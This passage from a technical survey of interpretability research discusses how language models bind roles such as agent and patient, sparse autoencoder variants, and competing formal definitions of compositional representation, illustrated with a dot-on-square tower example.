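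However, the full vector's near-perfect scores come from pairs of people that the probe had seen in training. When the researchers trained the probe on two pairs and tested it on the third, its accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283, well below chance. Accuracy was also below chance for the workspace part (0.320) and the remainder (0.281). Dawlah and colleagues attribute the below-chance results to the design of the probing test. Whatever the cause, the high scores show that the full vector distinguishes swapped sentences about people seen in training, but not that it has a general direction for "agent".

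At the token for the person, probes did slightly better on new pairs, scoring 0.594 to 0.644 with the full vector and 0.510 to 0.524 with the workspace part. But the random subspace scored 0.575 to 0.713, beating the full vector in Qwen3.6-27B and coming close to it in the two Gemma models. Even the full vector is therefore weak on this version of the substitution test.

#### Steering

The second experiment added a role direction to the vectors. The researchers fitted this direction from the gradient of the model's answer, which measures how the answer responds to small changes in the vector. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing towards "agent" raised the log-odds by 0.94, and pushing towards "patient" lowered them by 0.99. A random direction had almost no effect.

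A push can change the answer without changing the binding. In the set of sentences above, the average log-odds are 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. A push that only makes the model more likely to answer "doctor" could raise both averages by 0.9 and leave the gap at 10.25. A push that changes the doctor's role should have more effect on sentences where the doctor doesn't already have the new role, so the gap should shrink.

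The researchers' binding score is positive when the gap shrinks. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push along the role direction gave a score of −0.18, while a control push along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence gave −0.22. In all three models, the effect of the role direction was indistinguishable from that of such controls.

This is weak evidence against binding, because a check on the editing method also failed. Dawlah and colleagues tried to replace the direction for one person's word with the direction for another's, for example "doctor" with "nurse". The probability of the new answer rose by at most 0.0048, below the minimum of 0.05 they had required. They accept that their edits may have been too weak to affect binding.

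#### Ablation

In the third experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active workspace directions from the vector and compared the damage to two abilities: naming the person in a given role, and recalling which person in the sentence matched a professional cue. They subtracted the proportional loss on the recall question from that on the role question to get a binding-specific deficit.

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the directions at the person's token lowered accuracy on the role question from 0.990 to 0.740. The binding-specific deficit was 0.275, compared with 0.006 for a random subspace of the same size. Two other versions of the lens gave similar deficits. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence had no effect. Qwen3.6-27B showed almost no deficit at either place.

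Dawlah and colleagues report binding-specific damage in only one model, but their result for Gemma-3-12B is inconclusive. At the person's token, accuracy on the role question fell from 0.883 to 0.736 and the deficit was 0.273, almost the same as in the larger model. They set this result aside because their rule required the role and recall questions to be about equally easy before the ablation, and in this case they weren't. The random subspace also caused a larger deficit here (0.101). The rule is reasonable, but excluding the result doesn't show that the workspace plays no part in this model's binding.

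Removing the workspace part harms binding even though probes can't read roles from it. One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that the workspace part contains the person's identity, which the model needs to match the person with role information stored elsewhere. In the lookback mechanism, for example, changing only the pointer or only the address breaks a link, although neither alone contains the relation.

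The evidence that the workspace is close to a bag of concepts comes mainly from the probes and applies to simple English sentences at one layer of each model. The ablation suggests that at least one model still depends on those concepts to track roles.

### Supervised slots and other repairs

Some researchers add labels to an SAE's training so that chosen latents have known meanings. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reserved one latent, or slot, for each of a set of relations, such as birth city or university. They first trained the SAE on GPT-2's activations in the usual way, then trained it further with added objectives that rewarded it for activating the right slot for each question, keeping the slots separate from the other latents, and making the answer predictable from the slots.

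The first task had six relations and 1,000 invented people. Switching from one slot to another made the model answer a different question about the same person 94.8% of the time. A second task had 20 relations and questions that combined two of them. In that task, swaps succeeded four times as often as with a standard SAE. Yang and colleagues caution that the one-to-one match between slots and relations comes from the training objective and may not reflect how the model organises the information.

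The slots identify relations but not the order in which they apply. "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" and "Who is the mentor of the classmate of Barbara?" involve the same two relations and the same person, so a list containing only "classmate" and "mentor" would fit both. Slots such as "dot on top" and "dot underneath" would preserve roles, but someone would have to choose the roles in advance, and a scene with two towers would still be ambiguous.

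Other repairs try to obtain simpler latents. Matryoshka SAEs train a series of nested dictionaries, so the smallest one has to reconstruct the activations on its own and tends to keep general features. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, cite benchmark results in which this substantially reduced splitting, absorption and composition, but add that some latents remain redundant or composite. Their method repeatedly retrains such an SAE and keeps the latents that contribute most to the model's predictions. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, it had a core of 197 latents.

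Replacing latents for combinations such as "red triangle" with separate latents for "red" and "triangle" makes a dictionary smaller and easier to understand. But if the network stored the pairing itself, this can remove the only indication of which colour goes with which shape. The simpler latents therefore need a separate record of how they combine.

Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training SAEs on the differences between tokens' vectors instead of the vectors themselves. If the difference between "dot" and "square" has one direction when the dot is on top and another when it is underneath, an SAE might find latents for the relation. The method would require choosing which pairs to use, since a text of 100 tokens has 9,900 ordered pairs. It would also miss relations that depend on a match between identifiers, because two tokens with the same ID have no difference in that part of their vectors,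 whichever ID they share.

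## Formal definitions of a compositional representation

To represent how its features combine, a network could use a code that nobody has thought to look for. A definition of compositionality that applies to any representation would let researchers test for compositional structure without first guessing the code. Researchers have proposed several such definitions. Three codes from earlier sections show how the definitions differ. The table gives each code's vectors for the four possible towers of dots and squares.

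| Tower | Plain sum | One term per role | Product of the objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot on square | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Square on dot | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Dot on dot | (2, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Square on square | (0, 2) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Only the second and third codes distinguish the swapped pair in the first two rows.

### The whole as a function of its parts

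In the philosophy of language, a sentence's meaning is compositional if it depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. The logician Richard Montague turned this idea into an algebraic condition in 1970, and Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, restates it for neural networks. Every input has a derivation, a tree that shows how it is built from basic parts. The derivation of scene 1 is ⟨dot, square⟩, with the upper object first. If f(x) is the network's representation of x, then f is compositional if there is an operation ∗ such that

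f(x) = f(a) ∗ f(b)

whenever x consists of a and b in that order. A map with this property is called a homomorphism.

All three codes meet the condition. For the plain sum, ∗ is addition. For the others, it is Ax + By or a product, provided we pad the object vectors with zeros so that parts and wholes have the same length. The plain sum therefore counts as compositional even though it represents both scenes identically.

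Almost any other code would qualify too. Suppose a network represents scene 1 as (7, 3) and scene 2 as (2, 9), for no reason connected with dots or squares. We can define ∗ as a lookup table in which dot ∗ square = (7, 3) and square ∗ dot = (2, 9), and the equation holds. Andreas points out that such an operation always exists if every input has its own derivation. (Strictly, different parts also need different vectors. If a dot and a star had the same vector but a dot on a square and a star on a square did not, no operation could produce both results.)

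Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, make the same objection with idioms. Some function maps the words of "He kicked the bucket", in that order, to its meaning, yet linguists don't consider the idiom compositional. They also object that the usual definition is all or nothing, while natural languages are mostly compositional with exceptions.

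The objection matters less in Montague's setting, where linguists have a grammar and a logical notation for meanings before they look for the operation ∗. A neural network has neither, so a useful definition has to restrict ∗ in some other way. The definitions below do this by fixing its form, by measuring the length of its description, or by requiring people to understand its parts.

### Tree reconstruction error

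Andreas replaces the yes-or-no condition with a distance. The researcher chooses a composition function ∗ and a distance measure. An optimiser then looks for a vector for each basic part so that the vectors, combined according to each input's derivation, come as close as possible to the network's representations. The average remaining distance is the tree reconstruction error (TRE), which is zero if the homomorphism condition holds exactly for the chosen ∗.

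For the three codes, the average error over the four towers, measured as ordinary straight-line distance, is:

| Code | ∗ is addition | ∗ is Ax + By | ∗ can be anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One term per role | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Product of the objects | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first column has a 0.5 because addition gives scenes 1 and 2 the same prediction, but the code's vectors for them are 2 units apart, so the two errors add up to at least 2. Addition can fit the other two scenes exactly, so the lowest possible average error is 2/4. The 0.5 in the second column has a similar cause, since every sum of one term per role obeys the earlier equation about sameness and the product code does not.

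A TRE score therefore describes a representation together with a composition function. The product code builds every tower from shared parts, but it looks partly non-compositional unless the researcher thinks to use a product as the composition function. In the last column, every code gets a perfect score. Andreas concludes that researchers have to commit to a restricted operation in advance. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) mentions addition and linear transformations as options.

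In the experiment closest to the dot-and-square problem, Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to play a communication game. One network received two objects with two attributes each and sent a string of characters, and the other had to reconstruct the objects from that string. Addition would lose which colour goes with which shape, so the composition function was Aθ + Bθ′, where θ and θ′ are the codes of the two parts.

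Pairs whose messages had a lower TRE tended to show a smaller performance gap between familiar and new objects (r = 0.50). But they also tended to do worse at the game overall (r = 0.57 between TRE and reward). Many had settled on trivial strategies, such as sending the same message every time. A constant message is easy to rebuild from parts, like the plain sum, so a low TRE is not evidence that a representation contains the information we care about.

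Andreas computed TRE for the vectors of two-word phrases, using addition to combine the word vectors, and compared it with people's ratings of how far each phrase's meaning follows from its words. Phrases with higher errors tended to get lower ratings, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.34). "Polo shirt" and "research project" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" some of the highest.

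Later papers applied the measure to other networks. *Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning* (2019) used derivations made of objects and relations to score representations of pictures. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) used syntax trees to split phrases in two. It then searched a restricted class of functions for the one that best predicts a language model's vector for the whole phrase from its vectors for the two parts.

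Some representations are easy to approximate no matter which parts the researcher chooses. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) therefore divides the TRE for the real attributes by the TRE for randomly assigned ones, and this control seems worth adopting generally. Unlike the substitution tests described earlier, TRE measures a distance, so it also counts differences that the network may ignore.

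### Compositionality as compression

Elmoznino and colleagues allow any composition function but penalise complicated ones. Their definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y.

Let Z be a table of a network's activation vectors, one for each input. They assume that the shortest program for a compositional Z has four components:

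- a language, which gives the probability of each possible sentence
- a sentence for each input, together called W
- a semantics, f, which turns sentences into vectors
- corrections for whatever f gets wrong.

The sentences aren't in English. They are strings of symbols, chosen because they make the program as short as possible. The compositionality of Z is

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W) = (language + sentences + semantics + corrections) / (semantics + corrections),

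where each term is the length of that component in bits. The ratio is high if the vectors express a lot and a simple rule produces them from the sentences.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pictures of random two-object towers, built from 100 kinds of object. Suppose also that each stored vector takes 1,000 bits, f makes no errors, and the language and any general rules take almost no bits to describe. There are 10,000 possible ordered pairs of objects, so naming the pair in one picture takes roughly 13.3 bits, and naming the pairs in all the pictures takes about 1.33 million bits.

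| Code | Vectors stored in f | Bits for sentences | Bits for f | C(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated vector for each tower | 10,000 | 1.33 million | 10 million | 1.1 |
| Unrelated vectors for each object in each role | 200 | 1.33 million | 200,000 | 7.6 |
| One vector per object, changed by a fixed rule when the object is underneath | 100 | 1.33 million | 100,000 | 14.3 |
| Plain sum | 100 | 1.23 million | 100,000 | 13.3 |

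The lookup table scores close to 1, the minimum, so the triviality objection doesn't apply to this definition. The definition also separates the second code from the third, which a fit with many spare dimensions can't do. The plain sum scores a little less than the third code because it leaves out the order, which is about one bit of information per picture. However, it scores far more than the second code, which does record the order. The scores also depend on the number of pictures, and with 200,000 the second code would get 14.3. So comparing codes makes sense only on the same inputs, and even then a high score doesn't mean that a network can tell the two scenes apart.

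Nobody can compute C(Z) exactly for a real network, which is the definition's main practical difficulty. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and finding the shortest program would require searching all combinations of language, sentences and semantics. Elmoznino and colleagues outline a way to estimate C(Z) with practical compression and optimisation methods, but leave the implementation for future work. They calculated C(Z) only for artificial data whose generating rules they knew. C(Z) fell, as it should, when each word's meaning depended on more of its neighbours.

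For real data they used a simpler version, C^L(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W^L), in which the researcher supplies the sentences W^L. They estimated the denominator by training a network to predict the vectors from the sentences, one example at a time, and adding up the bits needed to encode its prediction errors. This total is small when the network learns to predict the vectors from few examples.

In one test, pairs of networks invented languages for describing objects. Ordinary training produced languages with the minimum score of 1, which means that messages were matched to objects arbitrarily. Periodically resetting the networks and teaching them the previous generation's language produced higher scores. In another test, English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese captions had similar scores, but the researchers had to assume that all five languages are equally expressive, and the vectors came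 from a single multilingual model.

To use C^L on the dot and the square, we would supply sentences such as "dot, square" that name the upper object first. Like DISCOVER, this requires knowing the roles in advance.

### Additive factorisation and generalisation

The definition that researchers can most easily check fixes the composition function as a sum. In Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, each input has a value for each of several factors, such as colour and object. The vectors are decomposable if each one is a sum of one vector per factor:

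u(z₁, …, zₖ) = u(z₁) + … + u(zₖ).

Equivalently, a code is decomposable if the difference between two inputs' vectors doesn't depend on the values the inputs share. In the code with one term per role, replacing a dot on top with a square subtracts (1, −1, 0, 0), whether the object underneath is a square or a dot. In the product code, the same replacement changes the vector differently depending on the object underneath, so that code isn't decomposable.

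We can compute the best additive approximation using only averages. The mean of all four towers in the role code is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the mean of the two with a dot on top is (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting the first mean from the second gives (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), which Trager and colleagues call the "ideal word" for a dot on top. The ideal word for a square underneath is (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5). Adding both ideal words to the overall mean gives (1, 0, 0, 1), the vector for scene 1.

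Order matters here only if the researcher chooses "object on top" and "object underneath" as the factors. If the factors are "number of dots" and "number of squares", scenes 1 and 2 have the same values, and a decomposable code must give them the same vector. Tensor product representations with a fixed list of roles are decomposable. A code with unrelated vectors for each object in each role is also decomposable, so this definition, like the earlier analogy tests, does not distinguish the two.

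Trager and colleagues tested the approximation on CLIP's vectors for captions that pair an attribute with an object. On one dataset, they replaced 28,175 caption vectors with sums of 360 ideal words, and the share of pictures matched to the right pair rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a dataset of shoes, the share fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. The approximation is useful, but these tests can't detect binding errors because each caption names only one object.

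The approximation can also remove real meaning. An image generator that receives the phrase "green house" may treat "green" as part of "greenhouse". It draws a house that is green when given the ideal word for "green", which is averaged over several objects, so the original vector was evidently more than a sum of a colour and an object.

Training may produce additive vectors because generalisation requires them, as Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They prove that some conditions are necessary for generalisation, whereas earlier researchers had mostly looked for sufficient ones.

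They require a linear classifier that learns from a few combinations of concept values to recognise every combination, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it learned from. For concepts with two values each and a standard training method, they prove that the vectors must be decomposable and that changes in different concepts must shift the vectors in directions at right angles to each other.

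The proof covers two kinds of training set. With k concepts, one kind contains 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The other contains only k + 1, which are a starting combination and, for each concept, a combination that differs from it only in that concept. For the towers, both kinds contain three of the four combinations. With ten concepts, they contain 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations. The role code has the required geometry, because changing the upper object moves the vector along (1, −1, 0, 0) and changing the lower one moves it along (0, 0, 1, −1).

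The requirement of identical probabilities is very strict, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. A network could generalise well in practice without meeting it. They report that three families of vision models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, partly have this structure, and that having more of it correlates with better accuracy on unseen combinations.

Uselis and colleagues open with an illustration that uses a swapped pair. Training includes pictures of a cat on a person, and the model must later recognise "a photo of a person" when the person is on the cat. A plain sum would pass this test, since a person is in both pictures. They acknowledge that a list of concept values can't capture how attributes bind to objects or how objects relate in space. The theorem would apply to order if the concepts were roles, but somebody would again have to choose the roles.

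### Diagrams and interpretations

In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) start from the computation instead of the vectors. They use category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine, to draw a model as a string diagram, with wires for variables and boxes for processes. A functor, a mapping that preserves the connections, assigns a concrete implementation to each wire and box. In the role code, one box applies A to the upper object, another applies B to the lower one, and a third adds the results.

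Nearly every model is compositional in this sense, including neural networks and bag-of-words models, so the triviality objection applies here too. A second mapping narrows the definition by assigning the wires and boxes to concepts that people understand. Tull and colleagues call models with a rich structure of interpreted parts compositionally interpretable. They note that transformers can be drawn as these diagrams, but components such as attention heads usually have no interpretation to begin with.

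An interpreted structure can be used to prove why a model gives an answer. In a toy example, a language model reads that Alice is with Bob in the garden. If its components obey the rule that "Where is X?" has the answer Y whenever X is in or with Y, repeated substitution leads from Alice to the garden. Writing such a proof for an ordinary network requires first finding equations that its parts obey.

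Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add a consistency condition. One interpretation, I_S, labels the parts of the diagram, and another, I_C, labels their implementations. If ⟦·⟧ is the functor, the two must agree:

I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧

For the two scenes, the plain sum also fits the diagram with A and B, but both boxes then leave their input unchanged. Since their implementations are identical, I_C must give them the same label, so an explanation that called one "upper role" and the other "lower role" would break the equation. In the role code, A and B are different matrices, so they can have different labels.

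Gauderis and colleagues also require each explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct its component's behaviour within a chosen tolerance. This rules out labelling every box "a mathematical function", which would otherwise meet the condition. "Copies the object into the first two numbers" would pass for A. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the shortest, and they give an upper limit on its length by adding the lengths needed to describe the wiring, the components and the link to human concepts.

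The last quantity depends on the reader, and the paper offers no general way to measure it. It suggests choosing a length measure that favours properties people tend to find interpretable, such as sparsity. The paper presents no experiments on trained networks, so for now its framework is better suited to checking an explanation's logic than to discovering how a network represents order.

### How the definitions compare

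| Definition | What the researcher must supply | Does order count? | Can we measure it on a trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphism | Each input's derivation | No, the plain sum qualifies | Yes, but almost everything passes if ∗ is unrestricted |
| Tree reconstruction error | Derivations, a distance and a composition function | Only if the composition function treats the two places differently | Yes |
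| Complexity ratio, C(Z) | Nothing about the parts | Recording it adds information, but a code without it can score higher | Not yet; the version with given sentences can be estimated |
| Additive factorisation | Factors and their values | Only if the factors are roles | Yes, with simple averages |
| Compositional interpretation | A diagram and a set of human concepts | Only if the diagram has separate roles | No demonstration so far |

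None of the five definitions requires a network to represent scenes 1 and 2 differently, so researchers studying relations have to test that separately, with swapped pairs. The measures that work on real networks need the most information in advance, and the one that needs the least is uncomputable.

*Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models* (McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues, 2024) surveyed researchers who work on the subject. They broadly accepted a proposed definition of compositional behaviour, agreed that models had not yet achieved it, and doubted that larger scale alone would be enough, but they were split on how to move forward. Models have improved a lot since then, so some of these views may have changed. Agreement on a definition of compositional behaviour also doesn't settle the choice between the definitions in the table.

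### Atoms and molecules

These definitions apply to a whole set of representations, so they don't determine whether one dictionary direction, such as a "red triangle" latent, is basic or composite. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose a theory that could. It assumes that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions, called atoms, from a fixed dictionary of M, and that the dictionary has a structure that allows the active atoms and their strengths to be recovered.

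They prove that this dictionary is unique if, in addition, every set of K atoms occurs together with sufficiently varied strengths. Under this condition, no other dictionary that fits exactly can use fewer atoms at a time, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K atoms at a time for some inputs.

This suggests defining a learned direction as composite if it is a weighted sum of several atoms. Peng and colleagues call such directions molecules. Since nobody knows a real model's true atoms, they used the 131,072 latents of their largest SAE for a Gemini embedding model as stand-ins. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the direction for the prefix "ab" was about 0.85 times the larger SAE's direction for "ab" plus 0.36 times its direction for "a". A "transform" latent in another small SAE mixed directions for mathematics, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues describe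 this part of their work as illustrative.

The evidence for stable atoms is stronger. In two embedding models, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across SAEs trained on different texts. The matches across sizes count against the view that larger dictionaries only split features into finer pieces. But a stable direction isn't necessarily basic, because a common enough combination could also persist up to the largest size tested. The number of latents that can be active at once also matters. A latent for the prefix "a" became less accurate in medium-sized SAEs and recovered in larger ones, but this dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest.

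The criterion doesn't determine whether "dot on square" is an atom or a molecule in the tower example. In the role code, the natural atoms are "dot on top", "square on top", "dot underneath" and "square underneath", with two active at a time. But a dot and a square are never both on top of the same tower, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply. An alternative dictionary with one direction for each whole tower has the same size, fits exactly and uses only one direction at a time.

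The criterion also misses parts that a network combines by multiplication, as a meta-SAE would. In the product code, the direction for "dot on square" isn't a sum of the directions for the other towers, so the criterion would count it as an atom.

Peng and colleagues use the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" to illustrate what atoms might represent. Their example atoms represent that the text concerns tennis, mentions each player, and describes a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. All of these would still be true if Nadal had won. The theory allows an atom for "Djokovic wins", but gives no way to tell that this atom shares a part with "Djokovic loses".
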